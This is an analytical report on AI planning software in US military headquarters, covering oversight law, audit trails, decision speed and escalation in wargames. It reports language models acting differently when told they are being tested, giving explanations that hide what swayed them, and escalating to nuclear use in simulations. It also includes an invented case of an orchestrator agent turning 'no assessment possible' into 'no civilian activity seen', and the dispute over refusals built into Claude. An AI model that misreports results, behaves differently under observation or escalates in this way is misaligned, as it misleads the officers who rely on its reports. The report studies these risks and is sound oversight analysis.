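Recent defence authorisation acts mostly require the Pentagon to report to Congress. The fiscal 2024 act requires notice within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act added regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029 and made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action when a president orders the use of nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers under the directive and tells the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Of these provisions, only the framework clearly covers the models inside planning software.

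The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but Congress had not settled the final text as of October. Section 917 of the Senate version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Programmers might then learn of faults sooner, but the organisation that wants the systems would also be judging them.

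A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. This may improve headquarters software more than rules about weapons do, provided that "incident" includes a bad recommendation that an officer caught in time.

### What does "does not autonomously select" leave open?

The Department of War's one explicit assurance about Agent Network is that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a broader claim in the Senate on 30 April 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, 2026).

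Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. If the word has the same meaning in the assurance, the assurance covers only the last choice in a long series. Suppose sensors and reports produce 400 possible targets in a morning. One agent drops 250 because nobody has seen them for six hours. Another drops 90 as duplicates or doubtful cases. A third ranks the remaining 60 and shows the commander the top five, and the commander picks one. By the directive's definition, the software has not selected a target, even though it showed the commander only five of the 400.

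Each of these steps can change the outcome. The six-hour rule would exclude a missile launcher that has been hiding under a bridge since dawn. A ranking based on ease of attack will place undefended buildings above well-defended launchers. A five-line summary may leave out a report that casts doubt on a target's identity, and the agents may never offer the option of waiting until tomorrow.

Human staffs have always filtered and ranked, and made mistakes doing it, but an officer can ask a colleague why a target is missing from the list. To get the same answer when agents do the filtering, a headquarters has to decide who approves the six-hour rule, who may change it, and how officers can see what it removed. The public assurance about Agent Network doesn't cover these decisions.

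The assurance also describes only the present system. Bloomberg reporters saw a revised doctrine for choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which on the four-level scale means acting under supervision. It adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and doesn't authorise any headquarters to let agents pick targets. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without saying which decisions are critical.

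### Who sets the limits: the Anthropic case

A supplier can also restrict what its software does, in the contract or in the model itself. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about whether suppliers should be allowed to do this.

According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using the company's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. The petition says that in September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions.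 He describes the two exceptions as "high-level usage areas" and argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command set the limits, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may stop it from working. The June memorandum made this general policy by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* directly connects this requirement with the dispute.

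Voters can't remove a company's executives, which is a good reason not to let those executives set military policy. But "all lawful uses" is a strong limit only where the law is specific, and the law on planning software is mostly general. Congress could write more specific limits itself, so that elected officials would make the decision instead of a company.

How a supplier imposes a restriction also matters. A commander can read a contractual ban before the war and plan around it, but a refusal built into the model may appear halfway through planning. In a chain of agents, the commander may not even see the refusal, because he or she can't tell an option that one agent refused to write from one that nobody thought of. The chain should therefore log every refusal, whichever side wins in court.

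The courts have split so far, partly because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two different laws in March 2026. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, and that the company's motives didn't matter. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,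 argued that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon and its contractors can therefore still exclude Claude from defence work, while other federal agencies may use it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A final ruling would settle whether the Pentagon may exclude the company in this way, but not which uses of AI a headquarters should allow.

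### What an audit trail has to hold

When several agents work in a chain, the audit trail has to show what each one passed to the next. In an invented case, agents recommend a strike on a warehouse that a database lists as a missile store. One agent searches the records, another examines satellite images, a third chooses a weapon, and an orchestrator writes the summary for a targeting officer. A full record might look like this:

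| What the trail holds | Entry in the sample record |
|---|---|
| Source data and dates | Database entry "missile store", retrieved today at 08:51, last verified 14 months ago; satellite image, three days old |
| Model versions | Language model, release of 2 June; image program, version 4.1 |
| Instructions | "List missile stores near the port that we can strike today", plus the standing instructions for each agent |
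| Tool calls | Database query at 08:51, image search at 08:52, no-strike list at 08:53 |
| Intermediate outputs | Image agent: "Cloud covers the building. No assessment possible." Orchestrator: "No civilian activity seen." |
| Rejected options | Wait for a new image at 13:00 (ranked fourth, not shown to the officer) |
| Human edits | Strike time moved from 14:10 to 15:10 |
| Approver | Duty targeting officer, under authority delegated by the commander |
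| Time spent | Summary open from 09:12:04 to 09:12:45; image not opened |
| Final order | Two bombs at 15:10, linked to the version the officer approved |

Suppose the warehouse turns out to have held grain, and people were working inside. An investigator who works backwards from the order will find that the image agent reported that it couldn't see the building, and that the orchestrator changed this to no civilian activity in its summary. Without the intermediate outputs, the error would look like the result of a faulty image or a careless officer.

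A second mistake was that no agent ranked the options again after the officer moved the strike from 14:10 to 15:10. Waiting for the 13:00 image had ranked fourth, presumably because it would have delayed the strike. The officer's change, made for some other reason, left two hours to look at the image. An investigator needs to see both the rejected option and the officer's edit to notice this.

The first row needs to show both when the judgement in the database entry was made and when the entry was retrieved. If it showed only the retrieval time, a 14-month-old judgement would look as if it had been made that morning. The same could happen with a record as old as the one for the Minab school.

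With the model version and instructions, investigators can rerun the case. One rerun proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the orchestrator makes the same mistake in 14 of 50 reruns, the headquarters has a recurring fault to fix. If the mistake never recurs, it was probably rare, or the reruns didn't match the original conditions. The trail therefore has to store the original outputs as well. The headquarters also has to keep the old model available, which may be difficult when its suppliers release new ones every few months.

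A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for these entries. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards particular answers, for example by making "A" the correct choice in every sample question. The models gave plausible reasons for their answers without mentioning the pattern that had influenced them.

Storing the audit trail should be fairly easy. If a headquarters handles 1,000 recommendations a day, with 50 steps each and 20 kilobytes of text per step, the trail grows by one gigabyte a day. Images take far more space, but the trail can link to a stored copy. Access is harder to arrange, because the trail is at least as secret as its most secret source and many investigators won't have the clearance.

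### Why clicks prove consent and not scrutiny

A simple log of the warehouse case would show only that someone using the officer's account opened the summary at 09:12:04 and approved it at 09:12:45. That is good evidence of consent and may be enough to establish who was responsible, but it is little help in judging whether the officer checked the target. Forty-one seconds could be reasonable for an officer who had studied the warehouse the day before, but not for one who had never seen it. A longer time would also be ambiguous, since an officer who kept the summary open for ten minutes might have been calling an analyst or away from the desk.

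An officer's actions are better evidence of real review than the time spent. An officer who opens the image, asks when someone last verified the entry and writes down a reason has probably thought about the target. The unopened image in the sample record is a bad sign, though the officer might have seen it on another screen. Patterns over many decisions are stronger evidence than a single record. If an officer approved 300 recommendations in one shift, spent nine seconds on a typical one and opened the source data four times, the log would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

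Officers will adapt once they know what their headquarters measures. If it requires two minutes per target, they can leave the screen open while they do something else. If it requires a written reason, they can paste the same sentence each time or have a language model write it. The headquarters could make better use of the log by picking 20 approvals a week at random and having another officer judge them from scratch, with only the data available at the time. The number of disagreements would show how good the original scrutiny was, which the log can't show by itself.

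### What outsiders have been able to see

In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent operational test office, from 94 people to about half that. Directive 3000.09 makes the office responsible for standards on collecting data after a weapon enters service. The office still publishes reports, but it had trouble getting data even before the cuts, as its long-standing request for reliability data on the Air Operations Center's software shows. With fewer people, it has to test fewer programs or examine each one less closely, and its public reports don't show how far it has done either.

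Legislators haven't obtained much more. On 12 June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth six questions about the planned update of the directive. Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which civilian-harm staff were dealing with the risks of such software. He asked for answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public. The Pentagon also hasn't released its Minab inquiry or its revised targeting doctrine, although the doctrine is unclassified. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

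No public audit appears to have examined the decision logs of Maven or Agent Network. Palantir advertises audit logs and tools that trace where data came from, and its software may well record everything in the table above, but the company is the only source for that claim until an outsider tests the software on real decisions. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the January strategy to raise demands for "logging and traceability of AI-assisted decisions", but its forecast is written for contractors and based largely on the Pentagon's need to pass financial audits. The official who doubted that anyone could govern all the Pentagon's agents also told Defense One that just keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

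The Pentagon's inspector general could test the logs without publishing any secrets. An investigator would pick 20 past decisions at random and try to reconstruct each one using only the stored record, without asking the people involved. If all 20 attempts succeeded, the investigator could say with 95 percent confidence that more than 86 percent of all decisions could be reconstructed this way. Any failures would show the headquarters which entries were missing before it needed them for a real investigation.

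## Does headquarters AI shorten the decision cycle or move the delay elsewhere?

A headquarters' decision cycle starts when new information arrives and ends when a unit carries out an order. It includes analysis, planning, approval and transmission. Software has made some of these stages much faster, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long the whole cycle takes with and without it, so the overall gain is unknown.

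### The two positions

In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argues that the side that finds a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) want small staffs that can "out-cycle" China, which means finishing one decision and starting the next before the enemy has reacted. CSET applies the argument for speed to ammunition deliveries and the air tasking cycle as well, and suggests that AI tools offer a chance to rethink the 72 hours that air planners now take. Advocates also expect having more options to help, since a commander with ten is more likely to find one the enemy hasn't prepared for.

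The opposing view is that faster analysis sends more work to lawyers, commanders, radio operators and aircrews, who work no faster than before. No author makes this whole argument, but several make parts of it. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) warns that uneven automation leaves teams that depend on each other working at "vastly different speeds". Global Security Review points out that Army doctrine leaves final approval of targets and risks to commanders.

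Some critics also object to calling every slow step a problem. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that the military should preserve human judgment as a safeguard but increasingly treats it as a bottleneck to remove. A lawyer's ten-minute review lengthens the decision cycle, but if it stops a strike on a clinic, the headquarters has done better.

### What happens when one stage speeds up

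The gain from speeding up one stage depends on how much of the cycle that stage takes. If it takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a hypothetical decision cycle lasts 60 minutes and planning takes 19 of them, the typical time for people in the DASH-3 experiment. Planning is then 19/60 of the cycle, or about 0.32. If software plans ten times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.683 + 0.032) ≈ 1.4 and takes about 43 minutes. Even if planning took no time, the other stages would still take 41 minutes.

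That assumes the other stages stay the same, but software that plans faster usually also produces more plans. Suppose an officer needs six minutes to review each option:

| Stage | People plan, 3 options | Software plans, 3 options | Software plans, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| Plan | 19 min | 1.9 min | 1.9 min |
| Review and approve | 18 min | 18 min | 60 min |
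| Send the order and prepare | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 60 min | 42.9 min | 84.9 min |

With five options the headquarters still saves five minutes, but with six it is slightly slower than it was without the software. The officer can avoid the delay by reading only the three options the software ranks highest.

Delays also build up when many problems arrive at once. A planning cell that takes 19 minutes per plan finishes about three an hour, and a lawyer who needs ten minutes per plan easily keeps up. If the cell takes 1.9 minutes per plan, it finishes about 32 an hour, but the lawyer still clears only six. After one hour, about 26 plans are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four hours. The headquarters now approves nearly twice as many plans per hour, but most of them take far longer to be approved. Either side of the debate could cite this case, depending on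 whether they count the approved plans or time them.

The formula also applies within a stage. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If software gathered the data 100 times faster, the analysts' job would go about 25 times faster. But if that job took a fifth of the whole cycle, the cycle would be only 1.24 times faster. Analysts who report a dramatic speedup and commanders who report a modest one could therefore both be right, though Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection from someone with a stake in the project.

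A headquarters can also save time by doing steps in parallel. Canter thinks agents could help by alerting the relevant offices early and flagging tasks that can't be carried out. In the invented cycle, perhaps ten of the 18 review minutes are spent on questions that don't depend on the plan, such as whether a bridge is on the no-strike list. If a lawyer starts on those questions when the information arrives, the cycle falls to 50 minutes without planning software and to 33 with it.

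### The 20-person targeting cell

The best-known evidence for headquarters AI is a comparison of staff sizes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history. It had the support of more than 2,000 staff, while the corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell.

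The corps reached this level in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers find possible targets, check that they are lawful, rank them and assign them to units. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study includes no performance measures, such as targets per hour or the share of correct identifications, alongside the comparison. It also omits details of Maven because the system is in operational use.

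There are other reasons for caution. The 2003 staff worked in a real war, where a targeting mistake could kill people, and the figure of 2,000 is large enough that it may include people who did other jobs. The companies' engineers worked beside the soldiers during the exercise that Probasco's team observed, and it is unclear whether the 20 include any such engineers.

Even if the comparison is fair, it concerns labour, not time. A cell that does the same work with 1 percent of the people may still take just as long to make decisions. Later accounts, including those from CSET and CSIS, repeat the comparison without adding a measurement of the decision cycle.

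Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If 20 people split the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What have exercises timed?

Since 2025, most of the exercise evidence has come from Next Generation Command and Control, a US Army programme to replace separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data and AI tools. The Army's 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have tested competing versions. Like Scarlet Dragon, their exercises timed parts of the decision cycle.

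| Exercise | Part of the cycle | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, 2020 to 2024 | Passing a target digitally | From 743 minutes to under one |
| Ivy Sting 3, December 2025 | Clearing a strike | From as long as 20 minutes to seconds |
| Lightning Surge 4 | "Kill chain" | "From minutes to seconds", according to the supplier |
| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | From sensor to decision | A goal of reducing the average, no figure |
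| Project Convergence Capstone 6, July 2026 | "Digital kill chain" | Described as shorter, no figure |

The numbers in the first row, the most dramatic in the table, come from a speech by Brig. Gen. John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps, reported by MeriTalk (2024). The 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, were recorded on the corps' first attempt in December 2020, so the row compares beginners with a team that had practised roughly every three months for almost four years. Both times cover only the transfer of a target to the unit that will attack it. The later time of under a minute therefore doesn't include how long the target waited for approval beforehand or how long the unit took to fire.

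Ivy Sting 3 is better evidence for the advocates, because software shortened a step that comes after planning. Before a strike, staff must check that the airspace is clear, that no friendly soldiers are in danger and that the weapon is ready. The major who leads this work in the 4th Infantry Division said it had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds" (Washington Times, 2025). Much of the delay after planning is also time spent waiting for information, such as a helicopter's position, and shared data can remove that wait.

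But in the same exercise, the artillery software couldn't calculate some of the firing missions. Detailed weather data for the guns still came from a system more than 15 years old. A strike that staff cleared in seconds could still be delayed at the gun. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, and its commander had expected problems with software that wasn't due until January.

The figure for Lightning Surge 4 is Lockheed Martin's claim about a system it built and the 25th Infantry Division tested. It comes from the company's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control*.

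The prototype faced no jamming at Project Convergence in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025). The 2026 exercises were harder. In Ivy Mass, a red team attacked the network with cyber and electronic warfare. One stated goal was to shorten the average time from sensor to decision, but *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) doesn't report whether the division achieved it. That measure also excludes the time needed to send and carry out an order.

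Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, described the July exercise as a test of "decision speed at the operational level". This somewhat overstates the level of the exercise, because a division normally fights at the tactical level. The Army plans to deliver the system later in 2026 to I Corps, a higher headquarters focused on the Pacific. Results from there would be more relevant to campaign planning.

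DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on a reporter's four days at the July exercise. Troops found the live tracking of units and some of the AI applications useful, but they also had overheated hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. An overheated antenna can delay sending a plan, even one that took only eight seconds to write.

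### More targets than strikes

The Iran war provides a rough test at full scale. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler also reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or 7 percent of the capacity the official described.

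The two figures may not measure the same thing, since "process" could include looking at a target and rejecting it. Commanders also may not have wanted to strike more. But the gap suggests that staff's capacity to process targets did not limit the campaign after the opening days. The limit was probably at a later stage, in approvals, aircraft or munitions, or in the number of targets worth a missile.

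CSIS reads the war more favourably, calling the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That may fairly describe output, but it doesn't measure the decision cycle, because staff assembled and approved the list before the first day began.

### Smaller headquarters

Headquarters AI could be valuable even if the decision cycle stays the same length, because it could allow a smaller staff, which is harder to find and kill. Large command posts are full of radios and vehicles. Benjamin Jensen's article in FlaglerLive includes a satellite image of a brigade training in California, in which the command posts' electronic emissions show up as bright red patches. He also points to Ukraine's "Graveyard of Command Posts", where static Russian headquarters became targets for artillery, missiles and drones.

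*The Machine Staff*, the War on the Rocks article on staff design, makes the most careful proposal, which is to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and keep largely intact the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. The deepest cuts would be to staff who compile data, and the smallest to those who can challenge the AI's analysis. The article recommends that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters first, and it opposes just giving every section an AI assistant within the old structure.

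A smaller staff also carries risks, because spare people help a headquarters survive a broken network or the loss of a section chief. Suppose a logistics section needs five specialties and each officer is available 90 percent of the time. With two officers per specialty, all five are covered 95 percent of the time. With one each, full coverage drops to 59 percent. An AI system could fill some of the gaps, but probably not during an attack that cuts the network.

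The proposal also makes planning skills harder to preserve than its author seems to think, because junior officers learn to judge estimates by spending years compiling them. If a headquarters cuts those junior jobs, it will need another way to produce the experienced officers it depends on. Regular exercises without the software would help, though they would take up some of the time the software saves.

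An enemy can also deceive the system with decoy formations and false signals, without hacking anything, and a small staff has fewer people to question the picture it produces. According to the article, Chinese procurement documents present decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the officer corps, which would make those headquarters good targets for such deception.

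Smaller staffs may also move delay into communications. Officers who used to share a tent would be in four vehicles several kilometres apart, so a question that once took ten seconds to ask would depend on a radio link. Jensen's team at CSIS found that its preferred design, in which people and agents continually revise a plan together, beat the alternatives in three Taiwan scenarios. But the team tested it with AI models, which can't show how a real staff would cope with broken links and too little sleep.

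### When is speed worth having?

A shorter decision cycle matters only if the situation would change during the time saved. Cutting a hypothetical cycle from 60 to 43 minutes makes no difference against a missile launcher that leaves after half an hour or a bridge that will still be there next week. It helps with targets that disappear between 43 and 60 minutes after the first report. A headquarters therefore needs to know how long its opportunities last before it can judge how much a faster plan would help.

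Many campaign decisions wait for something other than staff work. If a convoy needs six days at sea, or an allied parliament votes on Thursday, a plan finished on Monday morning is no better than one finished that night. Supply can also limit the pace of operations. A force with 600 missiles that fires 60 a day runs out in ten days. If faster targeting raises the rate to 150 a day, it runs out in four. Firing faster makes sense if the early strikes destroy enemy launchers before they fire, but it is a bad trade if the next shipment is a month away.

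Steckler makes a broader version of this point, arguing that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam. The comparison is a useful warning against judging a campaign by its output, but it doesn't show that speed was useless, since the campaign might have gone worse with slower targeting.

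Faster planning can also help by letting a commander wait. If preparing a plan takes three hours rather than twelve, the staff can start planning a dawn operation at 03:00 instead of 18:00 the evening before, with nine more hours of information. The operation still begins at the same time, so this benefit would not appear in a measure of tempo.

Speed also doesn't fix a bad task. Canter describes an order to merge intelligence and operational reports into a new tool by a fixed date. An official had signed it days before leaving, without naming anyone to contact. It had gone to the wrong offices, was weeks overdue when it reached him, and relied on technical infrastructure that didn't exist. He thinks automation would have improved the routing and the analysis but not the result. He has also seen cases where a late answer did the most harm, and there he would accept incomplete coordination.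 Whether to wait for an office that hasn't been consulted depends on what it would have said, which nobody knows at the time.

### What would have to be measured?

To tell a shorter cycle from a relocated delay, a headquarters would have to follow each decision from the first report to the unit's action. DASH stopped the clock when the plan appeared. A useful record would contain:

- the time at which each stage received the work, started it and passed it on, so that waiting is separate from working
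- the number of items waiting at each stage every hour
- the typical time for the whole cycle and the time for the slowest tenth of decisions
- the number of options reviewed, and of plans sent back for correction
- the share of orders that arrived too late to matter
- all the staff hours, including those of engineers and contractors

Suppose planning time falls from 19 minutes to two. If nothing else changes, the whole decision cycle is 17 minutes shorter. But if plans wait 15 minutes longer for a lawyer, the cycle is only two minutes shorter, and almost all the delay has moved to legal review. Planning is nearly ten times faster in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show how much faster the headquarters makes decisions.

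The comparison has to cover several days at a wartime workload, because queues hardly form in a short trial with one problem at a time. It also has to measure the quality of the decisions, because reviewers could shorten the cycle by approving everything within seconds.

The Army may already have much of the data. A sergeant at Ivy Mass told Bailey and Walker that the new systems let an officer follow each artillery mission from start to finish in real time. If the software stores those times, the Army could publish the average time for each stage without revealing any targets.

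## Could faster machine-aided planning make escalation more likely?

Faster planning could make escalation more likely if two rival headquarters react to each other's moves before political leaders understand them. Most of the evidence comes from games in which language models play national leaders, and these games leave out the officers who would use the software.

### How staff software could feed a crisis

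Suppose China begins a large naval exercise near Taiwan, and warning software in a US headquarters flags a possible blockade. Planning software proposes moving tanker aircraft forward as a precaution, and an officer approves. Chinese software detects the tankers, which US bombers would need for a strike, and recommends dispersing missile launchers. A Chinese officer approves that too. The US software then detects the launchers leaving their bases and issues a second, stronger warning.

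The second warning mostly reflects what the US side did, but the staff could mistake it for new evidence. Suppose they first put the chance of a real blockade at 5 percent, and each warning is four times as likely before a blockade as before an exercise. The first warning raises the chance to 17 percent. If the staff treat the second as independent, the chance rises to 46 percent. But if China would have dispersed its launchers in response to the tankers whether it was preparing a blockade or an exercise, the chance should stay at 17 percent.

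Faster planning leaves national leaders less time to notice that a conflict is escalating. If each reaction takes two hours instead of 12, the two sides make 12 moves between one morning's leaders' meeting and the next, rather than two. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that even non-nuclear military AI can shorten the time for decisions, and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that stability may depend on warnings not arriving faster than people can understand them.

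Weapons that react to each other without human involvement pose a different danger from faster planning. Two automatic air defence systems could exchange fire within seconds, before anyone approved it. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares interacting military AI to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms set off a market collapse. The comparison fits automatic weapons better than staff software, because trading programs sell without human approval of each sale. It would also fit staff software if headquarters supervised agents without approving each action.

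The center also suggests borrowing the "circuit breakers" that stock markets adopted after the crash, which halt trading when prices swing too far. Unlike a stock exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a headquarters can stop only its own software, and it may be afraid to do so if it thinks the enemy's is still running.

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination. They scored every action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

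No model showed statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. For a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, the figure was about 7 percent.

The scores add up actions, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more violence. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent actions, while Llama 2 averaged 4.4 despite about six violent actions per run. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took about three times as many actions.

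*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president after Chinese militia boats confronted an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each setup.

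GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore matched the experts less closely. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. Some later work describes the models as simply more aggressive than the experts, but these results are too mixed to support that.

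The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as pacifists, or as "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to their choices. The lack of disagreement may matter more to a headquarters than average aggressiveness, because a staff relies partly on argument to expose a bad plan.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes another Taiwan game, in which AI advisers presented long lists of recommendations covering nearly every aspect of the crisis, while human advisers concentrated on what seemed most pressing. A leader who accepts most of a long list makes more moves, and the other side's software can flag each one as a warning sign.

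### Newer models in nuclear crises

Those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two invented nuclear powers, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

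At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, though models sometimes reduced their violence. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme turned both into all-out nuclear war.

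GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 percent. The deadline fixed the turn on which the game would end, so a losing model had a last chance to act. It didn't give the model less time to think, so the result is better evidence of how an agent might respond to a brief saying that the chance to act will soon end than of the effect of faster planning.

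The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that escalated was therefore partly just playing well. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios are hard to separate.

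Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

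Part of the gap with Payne's results arises because they count games, while the benchmark counts individual answers. A game averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides together. Even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce at least one use in 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48 percent of games, which is still far below Payne's 95 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so much of the rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. The benchmark asks a single question, without an opponent or territory to compete for.

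The benchmark's most useful result for a headquarters is that the models' answers often changed between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

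A model may also behave better when it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 of them when it was included.

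The sentence might work as an instruction to be humane as well as a sign that the model is being tested, and Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Either way, a defence ministry that tells a model the purpose of a safety test may see more restraint in the test than its officers will see in daily use.

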